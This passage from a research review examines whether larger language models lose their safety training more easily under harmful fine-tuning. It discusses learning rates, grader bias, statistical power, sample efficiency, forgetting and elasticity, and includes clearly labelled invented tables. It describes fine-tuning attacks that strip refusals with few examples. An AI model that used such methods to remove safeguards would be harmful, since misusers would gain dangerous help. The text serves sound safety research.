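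Across all 32 models, the researchers found no general relationship between size and attack success rate. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in the gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and R1-distilled families. Some of these trends are weak evidence. The Gemma trend, for example, rests on only two models. The researchers also warn that developers' safety data and methods aren't comparable.

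Turning reasoning on or off can change which model appears safer. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe responses to 7.0% of one set of harmful requests and Qwen3-8B to 8.8%. With reasoning on, the rates rose to 21.9% and 15.6%, partly because the researchers counted a response as unsafe if the reasoning was harmful, even when the final answer wasn't.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 models, also concludes that the training recipe matters more than size. Within model families, overall scores rose quickly up to about 4B parameters and then leveled off. Qwen3.5 scored 59.0 at 0.8B and 73.4 at 4B, but only about three points higher at 27B. Besides safety, the overall score covers abilities such as writing secure code and avoiding factual errors, which probably explains some of the early rise. On the safety part alone, the four Qwen3.5 models from 9B to 122B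 all scored between 85.4 and 86.6.

Both surveys test models as released, so they measure how safe a model is before anyone fine-tunes it. A model could start out very safe and still stop refusing harmful requests after being fine-tuned on ten examples. But if training recipes affect starting safety this much, they could easily also affect how firmly a model holds its safety training, and a comparison of released models can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of size.

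### The same learning rate can push models unequally

Researchers may fine-tune all models at the same learning rate to treat them alike, as Bowen and colleagues did. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that this is fair. It argues that in full fine-tuning, the learning rate should be inversely proportional to the width of the model's layers. Each output of a wider layer depends on more weights, so the same small change to every weight has a larger total effect. By this rule, a model with layers 8,192 numbers wide needs half the learning rate of one with layers 4,096 wide. At equal rates, each update affects the larger model's outputs more, so that model may seem easier to corrupt.

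The evidence for LoRA is more reassuring. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that the best learning rate hardly varied with model size in nine models from 0.6B to 32B. It was about 0.001 at every size, and using that rate for all the models worked nearly as well as tuning it for each one. However, *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) tested 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate depended on width, and differently in each family.

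Bowen and colleagues' comparison may still have been unfair. They used a learning rate of 0.00005, 20 times lower than the shared best rate, and models that share a best rate may learn at different speeds far below it. Models also differ above the best rate. At 0.003, training became unstable mainly in the larger models, and Llama 3.1 8B ended all 16 runs worse at the task than it started.

Matching models by their training loss may not be fair either. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1B models to the same loss at different learning rates, and higher rates damaged general abilities more. They also found that doubling the step size roughly doubled the change in the model's internal representations but less than doubled the improvement in loss. A model trained with large steps therefore changes more by the time it reaches a given loss. For emergent misalignment, the experiment with different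 learning-rate schedules described earlier showed no such difference, so whether matching by loss is fair may depend on which behavior researchers measure.

LoRA's rank, which is the width of the thin side of its added matrices, is probably a smaller problem. O'Neill and colleagues used the same rank for every model, so the number of parameters they trained ranged from 3.1% to 12.6% of the number in the original model. But Thinking Machines found that rank hardly affects the early part of training and matters mainly once the added matrices reach capacity. Even at rank 1, these matrices have about 3 million parameters in Llama 3.1 8B, which should be plenty for learning a hundred harmful examples. The choice of LoRA variant could matter more. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that one variant, PiSSA, needed a lower learning rate than ordinary LoRA for every model and task tested.

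### An invented example of a reversed ranking

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a small model and a large one on the same 50 harmful examples at two learning rates and then sorts their replies to harmful requests. The numbers here are made up.

| Learning rate | Model | Harmful answers | Nonsense | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Small | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 0.0001 | Large | 55% | 0% | 45% |
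| 0.003 | Small | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.003 | Large | 50% | 45% | 5% |

The large model refuses less often than the small one at both learning rates. At the lower learning rate, it also has the higher attack success rate, because it learns more from each example. At the higher learning rate, its attack success rate falls below the small model's, but only because unstable training has damaged its ability to answer. A study that used only the higher learning rate would wrongly report that larger models hold their safety training more firmly.

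Tuning the learning rate separately for each model might give a third result. If the most harmful version of each model answered 85% of the requests, the two would look equally weak. The comparison would not show that the large model loses its safety training faster at a low learning rate.

### A method that worked at only one size

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a method for preventing harm from fine-tuning. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, they used millions of words of invented documents to teach a model that AI systems misbehave only in a special mode marked by a made-up word. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with instructions that placed it in that mode. If the method works, the model should behave well when the made-up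 word is absent.

The method was developed on a 120B model from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family. In that model, the special midtraining reduced the rate of risky advice after fine-tuning from 49% to 21%, and the rate of misbehavior on six broader tests from 41% to 17%. The same settings didn't work consistently in the 30B model. In the 550B model, they significantly reduced misbehavior on the broader tests but made little difference to risky advice.

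Comparing only the 30B and 120B models would have led a researcher to conclude that the method works better in larger models, while comparing only the 120B and 550B models might have led to the opposite conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues point out that they chose settings such as the amount of midtraining data to suit the 120B model. That model did best with 300 million tokens of the invented documents, and with 1.8 billion it gave risky advice 38% of the time. The best amount for the other two models could be quite different.

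The researchers take the results as a sign that size isn't the most important factor. But size could also have a strong effect that would appear if the settings were tuned for each model. Nobody can tell without repeating the tuning at 30B and 550B, which would be expensive because a single 120B run took about 690 hours of GPU time.

### Compressed models and models with experts

Large models often don't fit in the memory of a researcher's hardware, so researchers may round the weights to save space, which is called quantization. A 70B model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits. If researchers round only the largest model, they can't tell the effect of size from the effect of rounding.

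Rounding every model, as Bowen and colleagues did, removes that problem but may still hurt some sizes more. Rounding resembles the noise that Springer and colleagues added, which did more damage after longer pretraining, so small models trained on a lot of text per parameter might suffer most. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides some indirect support. It found that models also lost less ability to 4-bit rounding when pretrained with a method that avoids sharply curved regions of the loss, but it didn't measure refusals in that experiment.

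For mixture-of-experts models, researchers also have to decide what counts as size. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 30.5B total parameters, of which 3.3B are active at a time, and found that it learned about as well as a dense 8.5B model. They suggest a rough rule that also fits two larger models:

equivalent dense size ≈ √(total parameters × active parameters).

This rule gives about 10B for the 30.5B model and about 72B for Qwen3-235B, which has 22B active parameters. That would put Qwen3-235B next to the 70B Llama models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, so the apparent threshold at 200B would no longer separate them. But the rule is based on performance on business tasks and may not apply to safety.

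When applying LoRA to mixture-of-experts models, Thinking Machines divide each expert's rank by the number of active experts, which is 8 in Qwen3, while O'Neill and colleagues give every expert the full rank. Both choices are reasonable, but the second trains eight times as many expert parameters.

### Measuring the damage

Models rarely start out equally safe, so the result can depend on how researchers measure the change. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiment, harmful fine-tuning raised compliance from 0% to 73% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 18% to 78% in Llama 3.3 70B. The 8B model looks firmer if we compare final rates, but the 70B model looks firmer if we compare increases, since its compliance rose by 60 points rather than 73. If we divide each increase by the largest increase possible for that model, both come to about 73% (73/100 for the 8B model and 60/82 for the 70B).

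The right measure depends on the purpose. The final rate matters most for the risk of misuse, while the share of remaining room is better for comparing firmness. But even that comparison may be unfair when the starting rates differ, because the requests a model still refuses may be the ones it refuses most firmly.

Small models can also look safe because they comply with harmful requests but aren't capable enough to give harmful help. O'Brien and colleagues reduce this problem in one of their tests with a grader that marks refusals, incoherent answers and off-topic answers separately. Deniz and colleagues use separate graders to distinguish real refusals from other failures to follow instructions. An attack success rate alone would count all of these as "not harmful".

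The grader may also respond differently to large and small models. Ignoring false alarms,

measured rate = true rate × share of harmful answers that the grader catches.

Suppose a large model and a small model both give harmful answers to 60% of requests, but the grader catches 95% of the large model's fluent harmful answers and only 80% of the small model's clumsy ones. The measured rates will be 57% and 48%, a nine-point difference caused entirely by the grader. These numbers are invented, but many of the reported differences between sizes are about that large.

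Deniz and colleagues scored their whole survey with two different graders, which agreed almost perfectly. The results are therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of one grader, but both graders could favor fluent answers. A better check would have people grade a sample of answers from every model size.

### Too few models and too few runs

Most families come in only a few sizes, and a consistent trend across three models is weak evidence. If size has no effect and the scores are random, the chance that k models line up perfectly in either direction is

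2 / (k × (k − 1) × … × 1).

This is one in three for three sizes, one in 12 for four and one in 60 for five.

Random variation between runs makes matters worse. Fraser and colleagues' five runs of the same 1B model differed by up to nine points, which suggests a standard deviation σ of about four. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points between two sizes, a study needs roughly

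runs per size ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)².

Detecting a difference of 10 points between sizes takes three runs per size, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes about ten. Larger or more heavily trained models don't necessarily need fewer runs. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining doesn't reliably make fine-tuning less sensitive to small random disturbances.

Very large models can dominate a correlation with size because they are so much larger than the rest. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, two of which were versions of the same 671B DeepSeek model. Those two account for 78% of the total variation in size (the sum of squared distances from the average), so anything unusual about DeepSeek's training could look like an effect of size. Using the logarithm of size lowers their share to 43%, which is still large for two versions of one model.

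Pooling model families provides more models to compare, but they also differ in more ways besides size. Bowen and colleagues gave each family its own starting level, but this can't remove differences in training recipe within a family. A single slope fitted to all the families can also hide an exception such as Gemma 2.

### What a clean study would look like

A clean study would train its own models in at least five sizes, such as 1B, 3B, 8B, 24B and 70B, with the same kind of text and the same safety training. The researchers would have to choose between giving every model the same amount of text and giving every model the same amount per parameter. Ideally, they would train two versions of the smaller models, one for each choice. Saving copies during one long run would take less compute, but Springer and colleagues note that such copies also differ in how far the learning rate has fallen.

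The researchers would then choose a learning rate for each size, using harmful requests that don't appear in the final test. They would fine-tune each model on several doses, for example 5, 10, 20 and so on up to 640 harmful examples, and fit a curve such as

share of refusals lost = dˢ / (dˢ + Hˢ),

where d is the number of harmful examples, H is the dose that removes half of the refusals, and s is how steeply the curve rises. Comparing H across sizes avoids the ceiling effect. If H is 40 for the 8B model and 20 for the 70B model, the larger one needs half as many examples.

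The same models would also learn a harmless behavior of similar difficulty, such as formatting answers in an unusual way. If the larger models needed half as many examples for that too, their lower H wouldn't be specific to safety.

Testing five model sizes with eight doses, five seeds and two lessons would take 400 fine-tuning runs, plus some to choose the learning rates. The researchers would preregister the measure, the graders and the analysis so that they couldn't pick whichever combination gave the clearest trend.

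### Why nobody has done it

Pretraining is a bigger obstacle than fine-tuning because it costs far more. O'Neill and colleagues planned 1,008 fine-tuning runs on models of up to 32B parameters. Pretraining the five models on only 20 tokens per parameter would take about 6.7 × 10²³ operations, assuming 6 operations per parameter per token. If a GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, that comes to about 460,000 GPU-hours and $900,000. The 70B model accounts for 88% of that cost. Using as many tokens per parameter as Llama 3 8B did would multiply the total by more than 90.

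Academic groups can run many controlled experiments if the models are small. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* involved more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. But a study that stopped at 1B or 3B parameters would provide little evidence about the larger models people most want to know about.

Existing open models meet some of the requirements. Pythia, the family in Howe and colleagues' classifier experiments, has many sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, but it stops at about 12B and has no safety training. OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining, but OLMo has fewer sizes. Nemotron 3 reaches 550B, though O'Brien and colleagues had only three sizes to compare. O'Neill and colleagues chose Qwen3 over newer Qwen releases because its six dense models run from 0.6B to 32B, a wider range than the newer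 releases cover.

The closest affordable option to a fair comparison is probably Qwen2.5, which has seven base models from 0.5B to 72B parameters. Researchers could give all seven the same safety training and then try to remove it, which would eliminate differences in the safety recipe and in distillation during post-training. Canale's project, which trained the same seven models to correct other behaviors, cost only about $360 in computing. The amount of training text per parameter would still vary, and Alibaba hasn't published the pretraining data.

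## Do larger models simply learn everything faster?

Larger models might stop refusing harmful requests after training on fewer harmful examples because they are more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from each example of any kind. Bowen and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results. A large model would then hold its safety training no more loosely than a small one.

### Sample efficiency in pretraining

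The evidence that Bowen and colleagues cite comes from pretraining. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch and tracked how their prediction loss fell. Larger models reached any given loss with fewer updates and less text. The smallest model that could reach a particular loss needed almost 100 times as much text as a very large one.

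Their formula for the training curves shows where this advantage comes from. For a model with N parameters after S updates,

loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 + (2,100 / S)^0.76.

The first term is a floor that the loss approaches with more training, and the second is the remaining distance to that floor. Because N doesn't appear in the second term, a large model approaches its floor at the same rate as a small one. It reaches a given loss sooner because its floor is lower.

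By this formula, a model with 100 million parameters has a loss floor of about 2.83, and one with a billion has a floor of about 2.38. To reach a loss of 3.0, the smaller model needs about 21,600 updates and the larger one about 3,900, or 5.5 times fewer. To reach 2.9, which is close to the smaller model's floor, the difference is 14-fold. The advantage of size therefore depends on how hard the task is for the smaller model. An 8B model can easily answer a harmful request instead of refusing it, so a 70B model might learn to do so only modestly faster.

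Kaplan and colleagues also fitted the formula to much larger datasets than harmful fine-tuning uses. Their smallest had 22 million tokens, while a hundred harmful examples of 200 tokens each would total 20,000. They warn that their fits were poor for the smallest datasets.

### Sample efficiency in fine-tuning

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much fine-tuning data pretraining saves. If a pretrained model needs 1 million tokens to reach a loss that an untrained model of the same size reaches after 10 million, pretraining has saved 9 million tokens. The saving followed a power law in the number of parameters and the amount of fine-tuning data.

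Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, compared sizes directly by fine-tuning models of 1B to 16B parameters on translation and summarization. Their results roughly fit

loss = A / (N^α × D^β) + E,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. To keep the loss constant as N grows, D must change in proportion to N^(−α/β). With LoRA, α was clearly larger than β, so a model ten times larger would need less than a tenth as many examples to match a smaller model's loss.

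Much of this apparently huge gain in learning speed is again a head start, because in this formula doubling the data removes the same proportion of the remaining loss (the part above E) at every model size. The exponents also varied greatly between tasks, and even the smallest datasets had 8,000 examples. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, a theoretical paper from 2026, derives a stronger effect, in which error falls more steeply with each added example as pretraining grows.

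The distinction matters for refusals because a model may already know how to answer the requests it refuses, and subtracting its starting score doesn't correct for that knowledge.

### Intrinsic dimension

Larger models may also learn faster because they need a simpler change to their weights. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) measures how simple the change can be by its intrinsic dimension, the fewest directions in which fine-tuning can move the weights and still succeed. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to all the weights, and training sets only how far the weights move along it.

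To measure it, the researchers freeze the original weights θ₀ and compute the new ones as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where P is a fixed random projection and z is a list of d numbers. Training adjusts only z. They repeat this with different values of d and look for the smallest that achieves 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 0.9 × 85% = 76.5%. Well-chosen directions might work with a smaller d than random ones, so the method gives an upper estimate.

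These are the results for two early families of language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on recognizing paraphrases and duplicate questions:

| Model | Paraphrases | Duplicate questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The larger model needed fewer directions in every pair. Under a simpler version of the method, which doesn't scale each layer separately, the one exception was BERT-Large, which needed 2,493 directions for paraphrases while BERT-Base needed 1,861. In a wider comparison of existing models, the number of directions also fell with size, but developers had pretrained those models differently. Aghajanyan and colleagues didn't have the resources to train models of many sizes with the same recipe. They did find that the number kept falling as a single model went through pretraining, so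 some of the apparent effect of size could come from better pretraining.

A model that needs fewer directions doesn't necessarily need fewer examples. Aghajanyan and colleagues relate the two through a bound on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The gap is at most on the order of √(d/m), where d is the number of directions and m is the number of examples. Reducing d from 896 to 207 would therefore give the same bound with 4.3 times fewer examples. But this is only an upper limit, and it applies to models trained only along those d directions, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such restriction.

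In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5 models at mathematics while training very few parameters. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of the score from full fine-tuning. However, that threshold is easier to reach for models that already score well. On one set of word problems, the 7B model scored 91.7% after full fine-tuning, which put the threshold at 87.1%, but it scored 88.2% before any training.

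Larger models still have an advantage if we measure improvement instead. On average over six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters gave the 7B model 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, while training 16 gave the 3B model only 29%. But model family also mattered a great deal, since Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models. The results may not carry over to harmful fine-tuning, which usually trains on fixed examples. With fixed examples, Morris and colleagues needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

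Zhang, He and colleagues report an intrinsic dimension below 20 for safety itself, because about 20 directions were enough to restore a damaged model's refusals. They took those directions from the gradient of a safety example instead of choosing them at random, so their figure isn't comparable with the ones in the table. They also didn't test whether the figure falls as models get larger.

### What the explanation predicts

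If sample efficiency is the whole explanation, larger models should learn harmful, harmless and safety lessons faster, and by roughly the same factor when the lessons are equally difficult.

If larger models learn everything faster, they should also have learned their original safety training more thoroughly, which could offset their faster learning from harmful examples. Suppose, as a simplification, that each safety example strengthens refusal by k and each harmful example weakens it by k, with a higher k in larger models. After S safety examples, refusal has strength kS, so removing it takes kS / k = S harmful examples, whatever the size of the model.

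Greater sample efficiency makes refusals easier to remove only if their strength levels off during safety training. If that strength has a maximum M and each harmful example reduces it by k, removing it takes M / k examples, which falls as k rises. Leveling off is plausible, since ten harmful examples can undo much of what far longer safety training taught. In this simplified picture, a model that learns faster has a higher k, and a model that holds its safety training more loosely has a lower M. Counting the harmful examples needed measures only M / k, not M or k separately.

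### Harmless and safety lessons

Larger models also learned political slant faster, which is the most direct evidence that the effect isn't limited to refusals. The size trend for political slant was about two-thirds as steep as the trend for harmful answers. The difference between the slopes, 0.023, is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.026 if the two estimates are independent.

But slanted commentary isn't a neutral lesson, because post-training may have taught the models to be even-handed about politicians. If so, both lessons had to override earlier training. The book passages in both datasets can't serve as a neutral lesson either, because pretrained models can already continue a passage.

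Fu and colleagues' experiment with inserted names is evidence against the idea that larger models learn everything faster. In three of six model families, the larger model was worse at learning habits such as mentioning Starbucks after a trigger phrase, which have little to do with safety.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models from 135M to 4B parameters to pause regularly while writing and label the preceding text as safe or unsafe. One version of each model learned this only in post-training, and another also saw such labels throughout pretraining. Among the versions that learned it only in post-training, larger models were much better at recognizing unsafe text. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from the limited range of situations in post-training data.

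That fits the prediction, but the larger models may have understood harm better before post-training began. Separating this head start from faster learning would require varying the number of safety examples. Labeling text correctly also doesn't make the habit durable. In the 1.7B model, harmful fine-tuning quickly erased the habit if the model had learned it only in post-training.

Evidence from other kinds of safety training that larger models learn faster is mixed. Canale found that larger models needed fewer examples to correct risky stated dispositions, though this advantage may disappear at the largest sizes. The experiment that restored refusals with one repeated example was too coarse to show whether learning speed differed by model size.

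### Testing harmful lessons against harmless ones

Bowen and colleagues' other explanation is that safety training itself is easier to remove from larger models. One possible reason is low intrinsic dimension. If a small change to the weights is enough to teach a large model to refuse, a small change may also be enough to undo that training.

If larger models hold their safety training more loosely, fine-tuning on harmless data might also damage it more. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports StrongREJECT scores after one pass over Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions. Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.204 and Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.224, a difference well within the reported uncertainty. This result doesn't support the explanation that larger models hold safety more loosely, but the larger model is only 2.3 times the size of the smaller, so the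 comparison could easily miss a gradual trend.

To separate the explanations, Bowen and colleagues propose testing whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behavior than for benign behavior. In a regression, this means fitting

amount learned = a(family) + b × log N + c × harmful + e × (log N × harmful),

where "harmful" is 1 for the harmful lesson and 0 for the harmless one. The coefficient b is the size trend for harmless learning, and e is the extra trend for harmful learning. Sample efficiency alone predicts a positive b and an e near zero. If larger models also hold safety more loosely, e should be positive.

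The harmful and harmless lessons have to match in length, format and number of examples, and models shouldn't score close to the maximum on either. A harmless lesson that teaches a new habit is an imperfect match, because harmful fine-tuning has to override an old one. If larger models give up all their trained habits more easily, using only that harmless lesson for comparison would make the problem look specific to safety. A second harmless lesson should therefore override another habit from post-training, such as a polite tone.

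Here is an invented example, showing how many examples each model needs before it adopts a behavior half the time:

| Lesson | 8B model | 70B model | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| End every answer with a rhyme | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Answer curtly instead of politely | 90 | 30 | 3 |
| Answer harmful requests | 120 | 24 | 5 |

The large model learns both harmless lessons three times as fast as the small model, and the harmful one five times as fast. Greater sample efficiency would account for a factor of 3, leaving a factor of 5/3 ≈ 1.7 specific to safety. If the harmful speed-up were also 3, nothing would suggest that size affects the firmness of safety training specifically. If the harmful speed-up were 2, the large model would still lose its refusals after fewer examples than the small model, but it would hold them more firmly than its other habits.

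Measuring the factor of 1.7 reliably would take many runs because it combines four measurements. If each had a standard error of 15%, the 95% interval would run from about 0.9 to 3.0, which includes 1, meaning no difference. Four times as many runs would narrow the interval to between 1.2 and 2.2.

No published study appears to have made this comparison across sizes. The closest is *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3 14B and 32B on harmful, safety and harmless data. One of its comparisons had the kind of matching this test needs, because the harmful and safety versions used the same prompts, order and random seed, and differed only in whether the answers complied or refused. But the study measured how well weight changes reveal what a model was trained on, not how quickly it learned, and its scores aren't comparable between the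 two sizes.

### Families that reverse the trend

Sample efficiency doesn't explain why larger Gemma 2 models learned less of the harmful behavior than smaller ones did. This pattern was at least as strong for political slant, so it probably isn't limited to refusals. Perhaps the larger Gemma 2 models learn most new behavior more slowly under the same training settings. But Fu and colleagues' attack on answer quality worked better on Gemma 2 9B than on the 2B model, so this can't be true of all new behavior.

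Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation may have caused the reversal, possibly by making the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, unusually vulnerable. Training the models on a harmless task, such as ending answers with a rhyme, could help test this. If Gemma 2 2B also learned that task faster than the larger models did, something in its training would have made it easier to change in general. If it learned the task more slowly but still stopped refusing sooner, the weakness would lie in its safety training.

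## Do larger models forget less, or return to their pretraining more readily?

How long safety training lasts may depend on how well a model keeps what it learned earlier, as well as on how fast it learns. Two lines of research make opposite predictions about the effect of model size. Studies of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new, suggest that larger pretrained models retain more, so their refusals should last longer. Research on elasticity, the tendency of a trained model to return toward its pretraining behavior under further training, suggests that larger models return faster and should therefore lose their refusals sooner.

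### Evidence that larger networks forget less

The best-known evidence that larger models forget less comes mostly from image classifiers. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, pretrained networks on about 14 million labeled images. They then trained the networks to distinguish five kinds of object, including airplanes and cats, and then five others, including frogs and ships. While learning the second five, a network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent.

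Larger networks also started out more accurate, which might have explained the difference. To check, the researchers stopped training some pretrained networks on task A early, when they were only as accurate as networks without pretraining. The pretrained networks still forgot less, and the larger ones still did best. Without pretraining, size made no clear difference.

Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that larger pretrained networks represent different tasks more separately. They measured this with

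overlap = Tr(K_AB K_ABᵀ) / √(Tr(K_AA K_AAᵀ) × Tr(K_BB K_BBᵀ)),

where K_AB contains the inner products between the network's internal features for images from A and for images from B. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of features are perpendicular and 1 if they vary in the same directions. In one network of 42.5 million parameters, the average overlap was 0.907 without pretraining and 0.466 with it, and among pretrained networks it fell as size increased. When the overlap is low, changing the weights to improve on task B should disturb task A less.

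Two other studies support parts of this account. Mirzadeh et al. (2022), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, found that wider networks forget less. One possible explanation they explored is that widening brings the gradients for different tasks closer to perpendicular. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained small image networks first on randomly labeled pictures and then mostly on a real task. In the larger networks, the units most active in the first stage generally overlapped less with those most active after the second.

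The advantage may depend on spare capacity rather than size itself. Harwani and Zheng also pretrained language models of 100M, 500M and 1B parameters, giving the larger ones more text. At all three sizes, models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at English than models that started with English.

### How much less do larger language models forget?

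Ramasesh and colleagues ran only a preliminary test on language models, with sizes from 57M to 8.6B parameters. They fine-tuned each model on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and the larger models were more accurate on the two combined. But larger models predict most text better anyway, so this doesn't show that they forgot less.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured forgetting in language models directly. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 41M to 1.27B parameters, and fine-tuned them on text from 12 sources, such as scientific papers, emails and code. They then measured how much worse each model had become at predicting its pretraining text. When the fine-tuning data included no pretraining text, the results fit

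increase in pretraining loss = A × D^β / N^α + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of different fine-tuning tokens. The other constants depend on the source of the text. For scientific papers, A is 1,523, β is 0.30, α is 0.74 and E is 0.06. Fine-tuning on 30 million tokens would therefore raise the loss by about 0.68 in the smallest model and 0.11 in the largest. Across the 12 sources, α ranged from 0.32 to 0.81, so making a model ten times larger shrinks the first term by a factor of between 2.1 and 6.5.

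Some small models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress. Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models must split limited capacity between old and new text, while large ones have room for both. But the choice of data could matter more than size. In the formula for scientific papers, replacing 1% of the fine-tuning data with pretraining text reduces forgetting by as much as making the model 6.4 times larger.

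This is good evidence that larger models forget less of their pretraining, at least up to 1.27B parameters, but much weaker evidence about refusals, which models learn after pretraining. A model that retains more of its pretraining might return to it more readily when something disturbs its post-training, as elasticity predicts. The experiment with tasks A and B is more relevant because the network had to retain something it learned after pretraining.

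### Studies that found no advantage, or the reverse

Forgetting doesn't always shrink with model size. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 3B, 7B and 14B parameters on chemistry questions. They tried many training settings and looked for the best combinations of accuracy on chemistry and on tests of older abilities. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at every size. All three lost a substantial part of those abilities when they reached high accuracy on chemistry.

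In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of sizes and abilities. They fine-tuned seven models of 4B to 80B parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on legal and medical data. How much the models forgot differed between families but didn't depend consistently on size, though small models forgot more in a few areas, such as citing sources correctly. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a modest general trend.

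Shenfeld and colleagues cite Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, as evidence that forgetting diminishes with size, but the original paper reports the opposite. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of BLOOMZ, an early multilingual model, on five tasks in a row, including simplifying text and writing headlines. They defined forgetting as the average percentage drop from a model's original score. These are the results on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

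| Size | Score before | Score after all five tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| 1.7B | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| 3B | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| 7.1B | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% |

Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. All four models ended near that, and the largest lost the most points because it started with the highest score, as Luo and colleagues point out. The 7.1B model lost 92% of its score above 25%, and the smaller models lost all of theirs. On a reading test, also with four options, the 1.1B model lost 81% of its above-chance score and the 7.1B model lost 66%. By this measure, the larger model forgot slightly less.

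The paper is therefore poor evidence for either trend. It does show that the conclusion can depend on whether researchers measure the loss in points or as a share of the original ability. The same choice can affect comparisons of refusal rates before and after fine-tuning.

### Why a small safety dataset might give way first

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases its theory of elasticity on data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely words need shorter codes. A word with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a word with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. Improving a model's predictions on a dataset is therefore equivalent to compressing that dataset into fewer bits.

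Ji and colleagues then treat a model's whole training history as a single compression problem, covering the pretraining data, the much smaller safety dataset and the data from some later fine-tuning. The model has limited capacity, so it can't compress all three perfectly, and each dataset influences the shared code in proportion to its size. Because the pretraining data is the largest, a code that suits it saves the most bits overall. They compare this to a region that invests in its largest city before its villages.

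When D₃ is small compared with D₂, their theorem gives

rate of change for D₂ ≈ constant × (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of change for D₁,

where |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the datasets. The change in each dataset's compression is therefore inversely proportional to its size. Suppose the pretraining data has 10 trillion tokens and the safety data 1 billion. If later fine-tuning changed the compression of the pretraining data by 0.0001 bits per token, it would change that of the safety data by about 1 bit per token, ignoring the constant. Two springs joined end to end behave similarly, since the same force stretches the weaker one further.

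The argument gives an intuitive reason why safety training is fragile, but it treats the datasets as one mixture and ignores their order, even though a model's latest training usually has a disproportionate effect. In a mixture, ten harmful examples would count for very little beside thousands of safety examples, yet ten were enough to undo most of the refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The theorem compares two rates of change and also doesn't predict how many examples it takes to break a model.

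It also assumes that the three datasets are statistically independent, but harmful fine-tuning directly contradicts safety training. The direction of the change is also unclear, because Ji and colleagues define their normalized measure so that a higher value means better compression, but they interpret a higher value as worse.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the ratio. In this theory, size determines how much detail a model can capture, but the relative fragility of safety training depends on the amounts of data. Larger models should therefore be more elastic if they trained on more text but had the same amount of safety training. Llama 3 8B and 405B trained on nearly the same amount of text, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a difference between them. Ji and colleagues leave it to future work to determine quantitatively whether elasticity increases with the number of parameters.

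### Testing for elasticity

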